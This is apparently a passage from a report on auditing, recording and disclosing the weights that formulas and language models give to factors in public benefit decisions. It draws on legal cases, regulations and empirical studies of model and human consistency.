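A model's weighing can be stable and still go wrong, because the model might apply one factor so firmly that nothing else in the file matters. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, which was legally irrelevant, and included a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o 25 times.

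GPT-4o followed the precedent more than the judges did, and the defendant's character did not significantly affect its decisions. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while 40 per cent of the judges did.

The stronger evidence of rigidity comes from Posner and Saran's changes to the instructions, since ignoring an irrelevant fact is not excessive rigidity. They told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, and it dismissed the defendant's good conduct as irrelevant in its explanations. The precedent, which the instruction did not mention, stopped influencing its decisions. In the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction, they also told it to decide as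 a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should look beyond formal rules. It still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons.

If a statute requires a council to consider health, writing "give proper weight to health" in the instructions may have no effect, or may change the weight of something else. The auditor has to measure the result with and without the sentence.

Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times with other models and settings. In 12 of those runs, the results were closer to those of law students, who had also followed precedent, than to those of the judges. Sympathy did affect Llama 4 Scout's decisions. GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one temperature and followed it at another, so it may be worth testing different temperatures, even though the setting is meant to control randomness.

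Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, measured rigidity and its opposite on one scale. They collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries. For each, lawyers wrote out the judgment the court had given, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and an ungrounded one that relied on reasons without legal support. The researchers then gave models 128 of the cases and recorded which of the three outcomes each model's decision came closest to. They also calculated the direction of its errors:

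direction = (rigid − ungrounded) ÷ (rigid + ungrounded)

A score of +1 means that all the errors were rigid, and −1 that all were ungrounded.

| Model | Closest to the court (%) | Closest to the rigid judgment (%) | Closest to the ungrounded judgment (%) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4 | 20.3 | 45.3 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7 | 14.8 | 30.5 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | −0.30 |
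| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 3.9 | +0.50 |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8 | 7.8 | 2.3 | +0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 | +0.75 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, err towards unsupported reasons, while commercial models err towards the statute's default outcome. The direction score needs careful interpretation, however, as GPT-5.6's +0.75 rests on only eight errors, seven of them rigid. The commercial models were no more rigid overall than the open-weight ones, but they rarely made the other kind of error, so their few errors were mainly rigid.

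The scale also compares only outcomes, so the right sentence reached for a bad reason counts as correct, and it assumes the court was right. A council could still copy the idea. For each test file, officials would write the decision they would defend, the one a mechanical reading of the rules would give, and one based on something the statute does not allow.

### How consistent are officials?

A model's inconsistency has to be compared with that of the people it would assist or replace. The Texas magistrates ruled the same way on similar cases only 76 per cent of the time, and agreed with one another even less often. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment upheld convictions more often when the precedent pointed to reversal than when it supported conviction, though with 31 judges this may be chance. The judges had only an hour to decide, and three of them gave reasons that supported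 the opposite of their own decision.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement about arguments either. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 90 by guessing.

Decisions can be inconsistent even when irrelevant changes don't affect them. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (2026) compared how physicians, psychologists and language models decided whether to certify people for disability benefits. Changing the arrangement of the information or the type of photograph did not significantly affect the experts or the models, but the three groups granted the benefit at different rates.

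Comparing the magistrates' 76 per cent with the 53 per cent for A's file would be unfair, because the magistrates' figure covers easy cases as well as hard ones, and A's file is borderline. The cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used had divided the appeal judges too. A fair comparison would involve giving several officials the same files as the model, without telling them one another's answers, and giving them some of the files again a few weeks later.

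Even then, inconsistency between officials would differ from inconsistency between a model's runs. Posner and Saran point out that judges vary because of their experience and how they think, whereas GPT-4o's variation between runs is pure chance. Officials who disagree about an applicant can discuss their reasons and perhaps settle on a policy, but when two runs differ by chance, there may be nothing to discuss except how close the case was.

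### A test plan

The council can test any system with a few dozen old or invented files. The files should include clear cases, cases where factors conflict, and borderline cases. The auditor should keep the files from the vendor so that nobody can tune the system to them.

| Test | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Runs each unchanged file 100 times | Both "grant" and "refuse" appear often |
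| Reorder | Swaps the sections of the file, or the order of two applicants | The grant rate moves more than repetition explains |
| Vary one factor | Raises need, health or compliance and leaves the rest alone | A stronger claim gets fewer grants, or a factor never matters |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Inserts a detail that the law does not allow to count | The grant rate moves |
| Rerun after an update | Repeats all the tests on the new version | The grant rate or the ranking of factors moves |

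The repeat test comes first because the other tests depend on it, and a few runs are not enough. If a model grants a file 95 per cent of the time, all 20 runs will agree in about 36 per cent of tests, and the auditor will wrongly record the file as stable. Yao and colleagues picked their 65 close calls using four runs each. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 still had an approval rate between 25 and 75 per cent.

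Varying one factor also tests for arbitrariness. If two files differ only in their health score, the one with the higher score is at least as strong on every factor, so the two form a consensus pair. If the model grants the stronger file less often, and the difference is too large to be chance, no sensible set of weights can explain it.

The council's lawyers have to decide which facts are irrelevant before adding them. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) separates changes that may properly alter a legal outcome, such as the severity of the harm, from those that should not, such as writing style, demographic details or a misleading reference to a law that does not apply. This is harder under a hardship statute than in criminal law, because an emotional account of an eviction may contain real evidence of need. The auditor should therefore change the tone of such an account but keep the facts.

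Models may well pass this test on average. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases governed by clear rules and found almost no effect across eight models. In immigration cases the average shift was only 0.8 percentage points, but it was concentrated in a single combination of scenario and model. An auditor who looked only at the average could miss this, so the results need checking file by file. Applicants may also reveal who they are through how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits to test whether a model is more likely to tell members of one group that they qualify. A council could run the same test with its own rules.

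Updates can arrive before the tests are finished. The provider withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview while Suttle and Lillis were working, so they had to rerun the original prompts on its successor to make a valid comparison. One file is a weak test of an update. If the model granted A's application 62 times out of 100 before the update and 50 times after it, the drop could be due to chance. The same drop across 30 files would be hard to explain by chance.

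A system can pass all these tests and still have bad weights. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models answer 30 questions about contracts several times. In one comparison, two models answered 24 and 25 of the questions consistently, but three and four of those answers, respectively, were wrong every time. A researcher can mark an answer about a contract as wrong, but the hardship statute gives no correct weight for illness, and the points table would be equally repeatable whether the council set that weight at 0.3 or 0.01. Officials still have to look at who gets a grant and who doesn't, and decide whether they can defend those results under a statute meant to relieve hardship.

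## Recording and disclosing the weights

Suppose the council refuses the terminally ill applicant in March and he complains in September. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and the clerk who scored his file may have left. Tests on sample files show how a system usually behaves, but he wants to know how much his own illness counted, and a court may want to know who decided how much it should count.

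### What a record must hold

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow their approach from judicial review in English law. They treat an automated decision as a process that starts when managers ask for a system and continues until someone investigates the results. At each stage, the people responsible should record what a later reviewer will need. Companies sometimes hide this information, but often it is missing because nobody thought to write it down.

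For the hardship grant, the record might look like this:

| Stage | What the council should keep |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | The reasons for buying the system, who approved the weights or instructions, the options they rejected, the vendor's contract |
| Building | The data and factors used, any fitted weights, test results |
| Deciding | The applicant's file and scores, the version of the formula or model, its instructions and settings, the output, the official's reasons, the letter sent |
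| Investigating | Audits, corrections, and a log of who has looked at the records |

Seven numbers are enough to reconstruct a calculation made with the points table: three scores, three weights and the pass mark. The varying-weight formula also needs seven. Reconstructing a language model's calculation requires the full text the model received, including any past cases the council showed it, and the model's exact version and settings.

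Even that may not reproduce the result, because a borderline file can get a different answer on the next run. The council should therefore save the original output and run the one-factor tests on disputed files while the model is still available, since the vendor can withdraw it at any time.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that the record must show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the manual. In *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case, the officer never read the letter sent on his authority. A description of the approved procedure would be unlikely to reveal this.

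Keeping everything is also a mistake. A reviewer who receives thousands of pages of logs may be no better informed than one who receives nothing, and logs full of medical details can harm applicants if they leak. Cobbe and colleagues recommend information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who will use it. The applicant may need one page, while an auditor needs the model's settings.

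Such a record can settle many legal questions without anyone having to understand the model. A judge can see which factors the council supplied, who approved the instructions and whether an official read the applicant's letter. The record is less helpful on the weights. If nobody specified any, the judge has to infer the balance between need and health, even with a perfect log of the model's inputs and outputs.

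### France: the weighting as applied to the person

Few disclosure duties mention weights at all. France's does. Under the French government's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a person who is the subject of an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask the authority for:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
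- its parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

The authority must answer in an intelligible form but may withhold legally protected secrets. Failure to reply within a month counts as a refusal.

The words "as applied to the person's situation" matter most for a formula whose weights vary. To satisfy them, the council would have to tell the terminally ill applicant how much his health counted given his other scores. Telling him that the formula contains the number 0.03 would hardly be enough. The words "where applicable" help him less, because a council that used a language model could reply that there was no weighting to communicate.

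The right has worked badly in practice. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, describe a 2023 trial in which researchers used this right and two related ones to ask public and private bodies about 14 algorithms. These ranged from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Only six requests got an answer on the substance, and five of those answers were refusals. The sixth came from Pôle Emploi, the public employment service, which sent the source code of its program for prioritising jobseekers' emails.

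Fourteen requests are too few to measure how often French authorities comply, and the tax office has an obvious reason to keep its fraud model secret. But information about a turnstile should not be hard to get.

The penalty for ignoring the duty may also be small. French authorities must state on a decision that they used an algorithm, because otherwise nobody would know to ask about it. The Senate added this requirement against the government's wishes. But in a dispute over a parking charge in Lyon, the French tribunal for paid parking (CCSP) held that omitting the notice affected neither the procedure nor the debt, according to its *Fiche d’analyse de la décision* (2020).

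### The EU: an explanation the person can use

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

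An Austrian court held that this answer was inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. A second court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum CK should get: her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The ranges matter because equal weights mean little unless the factors are on comparable scales.

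The second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It based this on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people who face a fully automated decision are entitled to give their point of view and contest the result, and cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons.

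The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. One acceptable method might be to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

That suggestion is especially useful for systems without written weights, because anyone with access to the system can change an input and run it again. But it does not fully replace the weights. If the council told the terminally ill applicant only that a higher need score would have got him a grant, he could not argue that illness should have counted for more.

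The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Since the Court's *SCHUFA* ruling, these can include a score that another company relies on heavily. If an official genuinely makes the decision, the applicant may have to use national law instead.

### Airline displays: weights for anyone who asks

A 1984 American rule went further than either of these. Travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned, and tended to choose flights near the top of the screen. These airlines could therefore win bookings by ranking their own flights above those that suited the traveller better, as the US government explained in the Federal Register (1997).

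The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *14 CFR § 255.4*, 2012) banned ranking flights by the airline's identity. It also required each system to give anyone who asked its current criteria for ordering flights, "the weight given to each criterion" and the specifications its programmers had used.

This duty applied even if no one had lost a booking. A rival airline could ask for the weights and look for bias across all flights, which no single traveller could do. A similar duty on the council would let a patients' charity check how the points table treats people with different illnesses, without waiting for a refused applicant to complain.

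According to its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations*, the Department of Transportation abolished most of the reservation rules in 2004 and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July of that year. The rule now in the Code of Federal Regulations is much weaker on this point. It requires a system that favours particular airlines to display a notice of this at the top of the results, but the prescribed notice does not include the weights.

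### Loomis: a sentence and a secret weighting

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales.

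The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The two sentences came to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. He relied on earlier cases in which courts had sentenced people using reports the defendants could not see. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that COMPAS considered his sex.

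The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as the number of his previous arrests (12), and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. The court accepted group data as long as the score did not decide the case, and it thought that using sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate.

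The court also set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help to show whether a person can live safely under supervision, but may not be the determining factor. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
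- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring
- its makers designed it for the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing

The court's reasoning is weak because being able to check the answers is not enough to challenge the score. Applicant A could confirm that the council had recorded 8, 3 and 6 correctly and still not know that A would lose the grant if 0.03 of the weight moved from need to health. Loomis could check the number of arrests but not how much each arrest added to his score. Because the method was secret, the two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while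 the state said the program compared men only with other men.

Secret weights also make it hard to tell whether a score adds anything to what the judge already knows. COMPAS relied largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. If the score mostly repeated that history, treating it as further support counted the same facts twice. A judge who knew the weights could allow for this, but a warning that the weights are secret does not show how much the score overlaps with the criminal record.

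Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result and wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand the program. At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

### What each design can disclose

The table applies the four approaches to the terminally ill applicant, who scored 4 for need, 10 for health and 4 for past compliance.

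| Approach | Points table | Varying-weight formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: weighting as applied to the person | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Effective weights of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.2 | No weighting to give |
| EU: the procedure and principles actually applied | A short letter with his scores and the weights | A letter that also explains how need affects the weight of health | Tested changes to his file; stated reasons alone are doubtful |
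| Airline rule: the weight of each criterion, for anyone | The council publishes the table | The council publishes the formula, since need and health have no single weight | The council cannot comply |
| *Loomis*: a warning about secret weighting | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | A warning that nobody knows the weights |

The points table is easy to explain. The applicant got 2.0 points for need, 3.0 for health and 0.8 for compliance, which left him 0.2 short. One more point for need or compliance would have been enough. He can now challenge either his scores or the weight of 0.3 for health.

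The varying-weight formula needs more care. His total was:

0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.03 × 4 × 10 = 2.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4.0

An extra point of need would have added 0.5 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.8, and an extra point of health would have added 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 if the scale had gone above 10. These are his effective weights. To show where his points came from, the letter should report 2.0 from need alone, 0.8 from compliance and 1.2 from need and health together. Multiplying the effective weights by his scores would give 3.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 5.2, which is too high because it counts the combined effect of need and health twice.

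The letter should also tell him what would have changed the result. He would have passed with a need score of 6.5, but even a perfect compliance score would have left him at 5.2. Having to write to a dying man that his illness counted for little because he was not poor enough might make the council reconsider its formula.

With a language model, the council can disclose the instructions it gave the model, the text the model received, and what happened when the council changed the file. If the council refused A after a single run of a model that grants the same file 62 times out of 100, an honest letter to A would have to say that chance played a large part. No council would want to send that letter, which is a good reason not to decide A's case on one run.

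### Do a model's reasons match its weighing?

The model's own explanation may not describe what drove the result. The council will still be tempted to copy it into the letter instead, because models write fluent explanations and this one may mention every factor in the statute.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) used known weights to test whether language models can accurately report how they make choices. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to have particular preferences across 100 kinds of choice, each with five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a condo. They then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute and compared the answers with the weights that guided the models' choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Because the preferences were new, the models could not have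 produced this result just by guessing what people usually care about. Further training on accurate reports improved the correlation.

So the models had some genuine access to their own weights, but 0.54 is not enough for a decision letter. If both sets of weights follow a bell curve, the chance that a model puts two randomly chosen attributes in the right order is:

½ + arcsin(0.54) ÷ π ≈ 0.68

Guessing would score 0.50. A model's report that need counted for more than health would be wrong roughly a third of the time. Newer models may do better, but a hardship file is messier than a list of five attributes.

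In a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, models gave sound arguments for opposite sides of the same legal case. A model that argues well for refusing an application might therefore have argued equally well for granting it.

A stated reason can also leave out the factor that decided the outcome. In the 2026 refund study by Yao and colleagues, a letter telling the guest that the hot-water problem was a minor inconvenience would have concealed that the model had compared the problem with worse past cases.

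The council can treat a stated reason as a claim to test. Suppose the model refuses the terminally ill applicant and blames his low need. The council runs his file 100 times, then changes one factor at a time:

| Version of the file | Grants in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 |
| Need raised from 4 to 7 | 33 |
| Compliance raised from 4 to 7 | 80 |

On these invented figures, the stated reason is misleading. A much higher need score made almost no difference, whereas better compliance would probably have won him the grant. The letter should report this, and the council should ask whether it can defend a model that gives a dying man's compliance record so much weight. The test is incomplete, because two factors may matter only in combination, but it provides the kind of explanation the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested.

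### Trade secrets

Vendors object that disclosing weights would let competitors copy their products. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person affected by the decision may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judges saw the weights.

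A public body can avoid much of the dispute over disclosure before it buys a system. Cobbe and colleagues recommend contracts that let the buyer audit suppliers and require information from them. They mention an Australian who could not find out how a system had calculated a rent subsidy because the software was a third party's intellectual property. If councillors choose the weights themselves, as they should for a hardship grant, the weights are public policy and the vendor has no secret to protect.

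The commercial value of secret weights may also be smaller than vendors claim. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with only four facts about each person (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. For language models, the vendor's secrecy matters little, because an applicant could learn nothing from reading billions of parameters, and the council can publish its own instructions and test results without revealing the parameters.

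### Gaming

Another objection is that people who know the weights will adjust their answers. How serious this is depends on what they can change. An applicant cannot alter their compliance record, which the council holds, and a doctor can confirm an illness. Need is easier to exaggerate, so the council should check bank statements rather than hide the weight. Secrecy makes more sense for a system that selects tax returns for investigation, because a published threshold would show people how much they could safely hide.

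Disclosing details only after a decision can also reduce the risk of gaming. The French and EU rights let people ask about a decision that an authority or company has already made, so they learn the details too late to shape that application, though not the next one. But applicants are not the only people who might game a ranking. In the case of the airline rule, the airlines that owned the booking systems could distort the results more than any traveller could, and secrecy would have protected them.

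### Reasons written afterwards

If a council asks a model in September why it refused an application in March, the model generates a new explanation rather than recalling the decision. That explanation will usually be a plausible account of the file. Saving the reasons when the decision is made prevents them from being tailored to the complaint, but does not make them accurate.

Defenders of language models reply that people rationalise too, and three of the federal judges in the war crimes experiment gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted his statement, and he may well have been right, but nobody could test it. If a language model had passed the sentence, an auditor could have tested the claim by removing the score from the file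 and running the model again.

That is an advantage only if somebody runs the test. Human reasons have a different advantage, even when they are partly rationalisations, because later applicants can cite them. An official who tells one applicant that terminal illness outweighs a modest income will have to follow the same reason for the next applicant or explain the change. A model's reason carries over to later applicants only if the council tests it, adopts it as policy and adds it to the model's instructions.

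## Giving an official the final say

A council that fears it has delegated its power to a language model will usually have an official sign each decision. The model is then meant only to advise someone who has the authority to decide. That authority comes from the council or, in a minister's department, from the Carltona principle.

The signature solves the problem only if the official decides what the statute left open. Suppose the model recommends refusing the terminally ill applicant because of his low need. The official has made the decision if she reads his medical evidence, considers whether such a grave illness should outweigh a modest income, and then refuses him, but not if she only checks that the file is complete and clicks "confirm", even though the applicant receives the same letter in both cases.

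### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

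Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company can seemingly avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision.

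The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation.

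If a vendor scored hardship applications and officials refused almost everyone with a low score, the vendor's score could therefore count as the decision. The ruling applies less directly if the council runs the model itself, because no score passes between organisations. A court would then probably ask whether the official contributed enough that the decision was not solely automated.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among the member states dropped the idea. The Council of the EU, which represents those states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) and must still agree the final text with the European Parliament.

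### Meaningful involvement in Britain

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Significant decisions without such involvement require the safeguards that Huq describes, such as a chance to contest the result.

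Article 22B is stricter about health data, which the hardship grant uses. The council could leave the decision to software only if the applicant had explicitly consented to all the processing, or if a law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest. The council therefore has a strong incentive to call its official's role meaningful. If a token signature counted as meaningful involvement, applicants would be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because they would lose the safeguards without gaining a human decision.

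In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, proposed that someone with the authority to change a decision should review it before it takes effect. The reviewer should understand the system's limits and take account of the relevant factors. Every decision should be reviewed in this way, and the organisation should keep a record. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*.

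Under the draft, neither designing a system nor merely entering its data counts as meaningful involvement. Councillors could debate the points table at length without being involved in applicant A's case. The clerk who scored A's health at 3 might not be involved either, although the score took judgement. This doesn't conflict with the Italian rulings that place discretion in the design, because those rulings are about who chose the rule, not the ICO's question of whether anyone considered the person.

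Under the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision when it evaluates someone's entitlement to a benefit through profiling, but not when it simply applies a rule that people have set, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card. A points table that combines need, illness and past conduct looks closer to the first case, though the council might argue that the table makes no decision at all.

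Decisions can be solely automated even when the software is called "decision support". The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that many of these employers had described their tools as support for human decisions.

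### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

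These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the council's. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that update, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the delay did not change the duty of human oversight. A points table written entirely by people is probably not AI under the Act, so the duty would mainly affect a council that uses a language model.

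### The duty to ask about the tool

Huq argues that an official who signs a decision already has duties under English law. The argument starts from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although its predecessor had agreed to replace them. The new council had little time to select pupils for the next school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan.

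The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Huq would extend this duty to software. An official who relies substantially on a recommendation should ask whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as look into the facts of the case. For the hardship grant, that could mean asking whether the model responds to all three statutory factors and whether it gives A the same answer twice. The official would not have to run the tests personally. The recommendation could come with a note that similar files had received both answers in repeated runs.

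Applicants would find this duty hard to enforce. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. *Balajigari* (2019) helps the hardship applicant somewhat, because the Court of Appeal held that relevant information matters more when the discretion is wider.

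Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, doubts that this threshold is strict enough. He wants a more demanding duty to inquire when AI contributes significantly to a decision, or closer review when it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing threshold is adequate, because once an official relies heavily on a tool, information about it may become essential to a rational decision.

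The disagreement matters most when a council has done some testing, but not enough. Suppose it ran each test file once and noticed nothing odd. One run cannot reveal that A's result varies, but a court applying *Plantagenet Alliance* might find the testing poor but not irrational. The applicant would have a better chance under Craig's approach.

### Do officials correct the system?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assumed that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most research at the time suggested that they could not do so reliably. Green concluded that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. One reason people miss mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to use a computer's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. *Automation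 Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the concept to research on cockpit crews.

Newer field studies have more mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges who use reoffending risk scores. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on the scores.

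Judges who often depart from a score do not necessarily improve on it. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, only some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or certain violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

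*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites similar contrasts. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discretion by child welfare staff narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. Staff were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

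Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

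That result offers limited reassurance, because the university admitted very few of these applicants. The admission rate rose from about 4.0 to 4.4 per cent, with a margin of error running from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. At the upper end, the luckier score would have increased an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The officers could also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university meant the score mainly to help them decide which files to read first.

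*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines what people can add to an algorithm. It uses records from a trial at Georgia State University, in which software flagged students at academic risk. The trial randomly assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. The five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did using a list of 20 actions, such as telling a student to see an instructor.

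If the advisers had responded only to data that an algorithm could also use, their choice of action should not have helped predict how a student later fared, beyond what those data already predicted. For five of the actions, the choice did improve the prediction. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes mention money troubles and personal circumstances, information that was not available to the software.

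This test cannot prove expertise, because an adviser might learn that a student was about to drop out and recommend something useless, and the recommendation would still be linked to the outcome. The researchers also lacked the original risk scores, so the study does not measure how often advisers corrected those scores. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State saw significant benefits for students.

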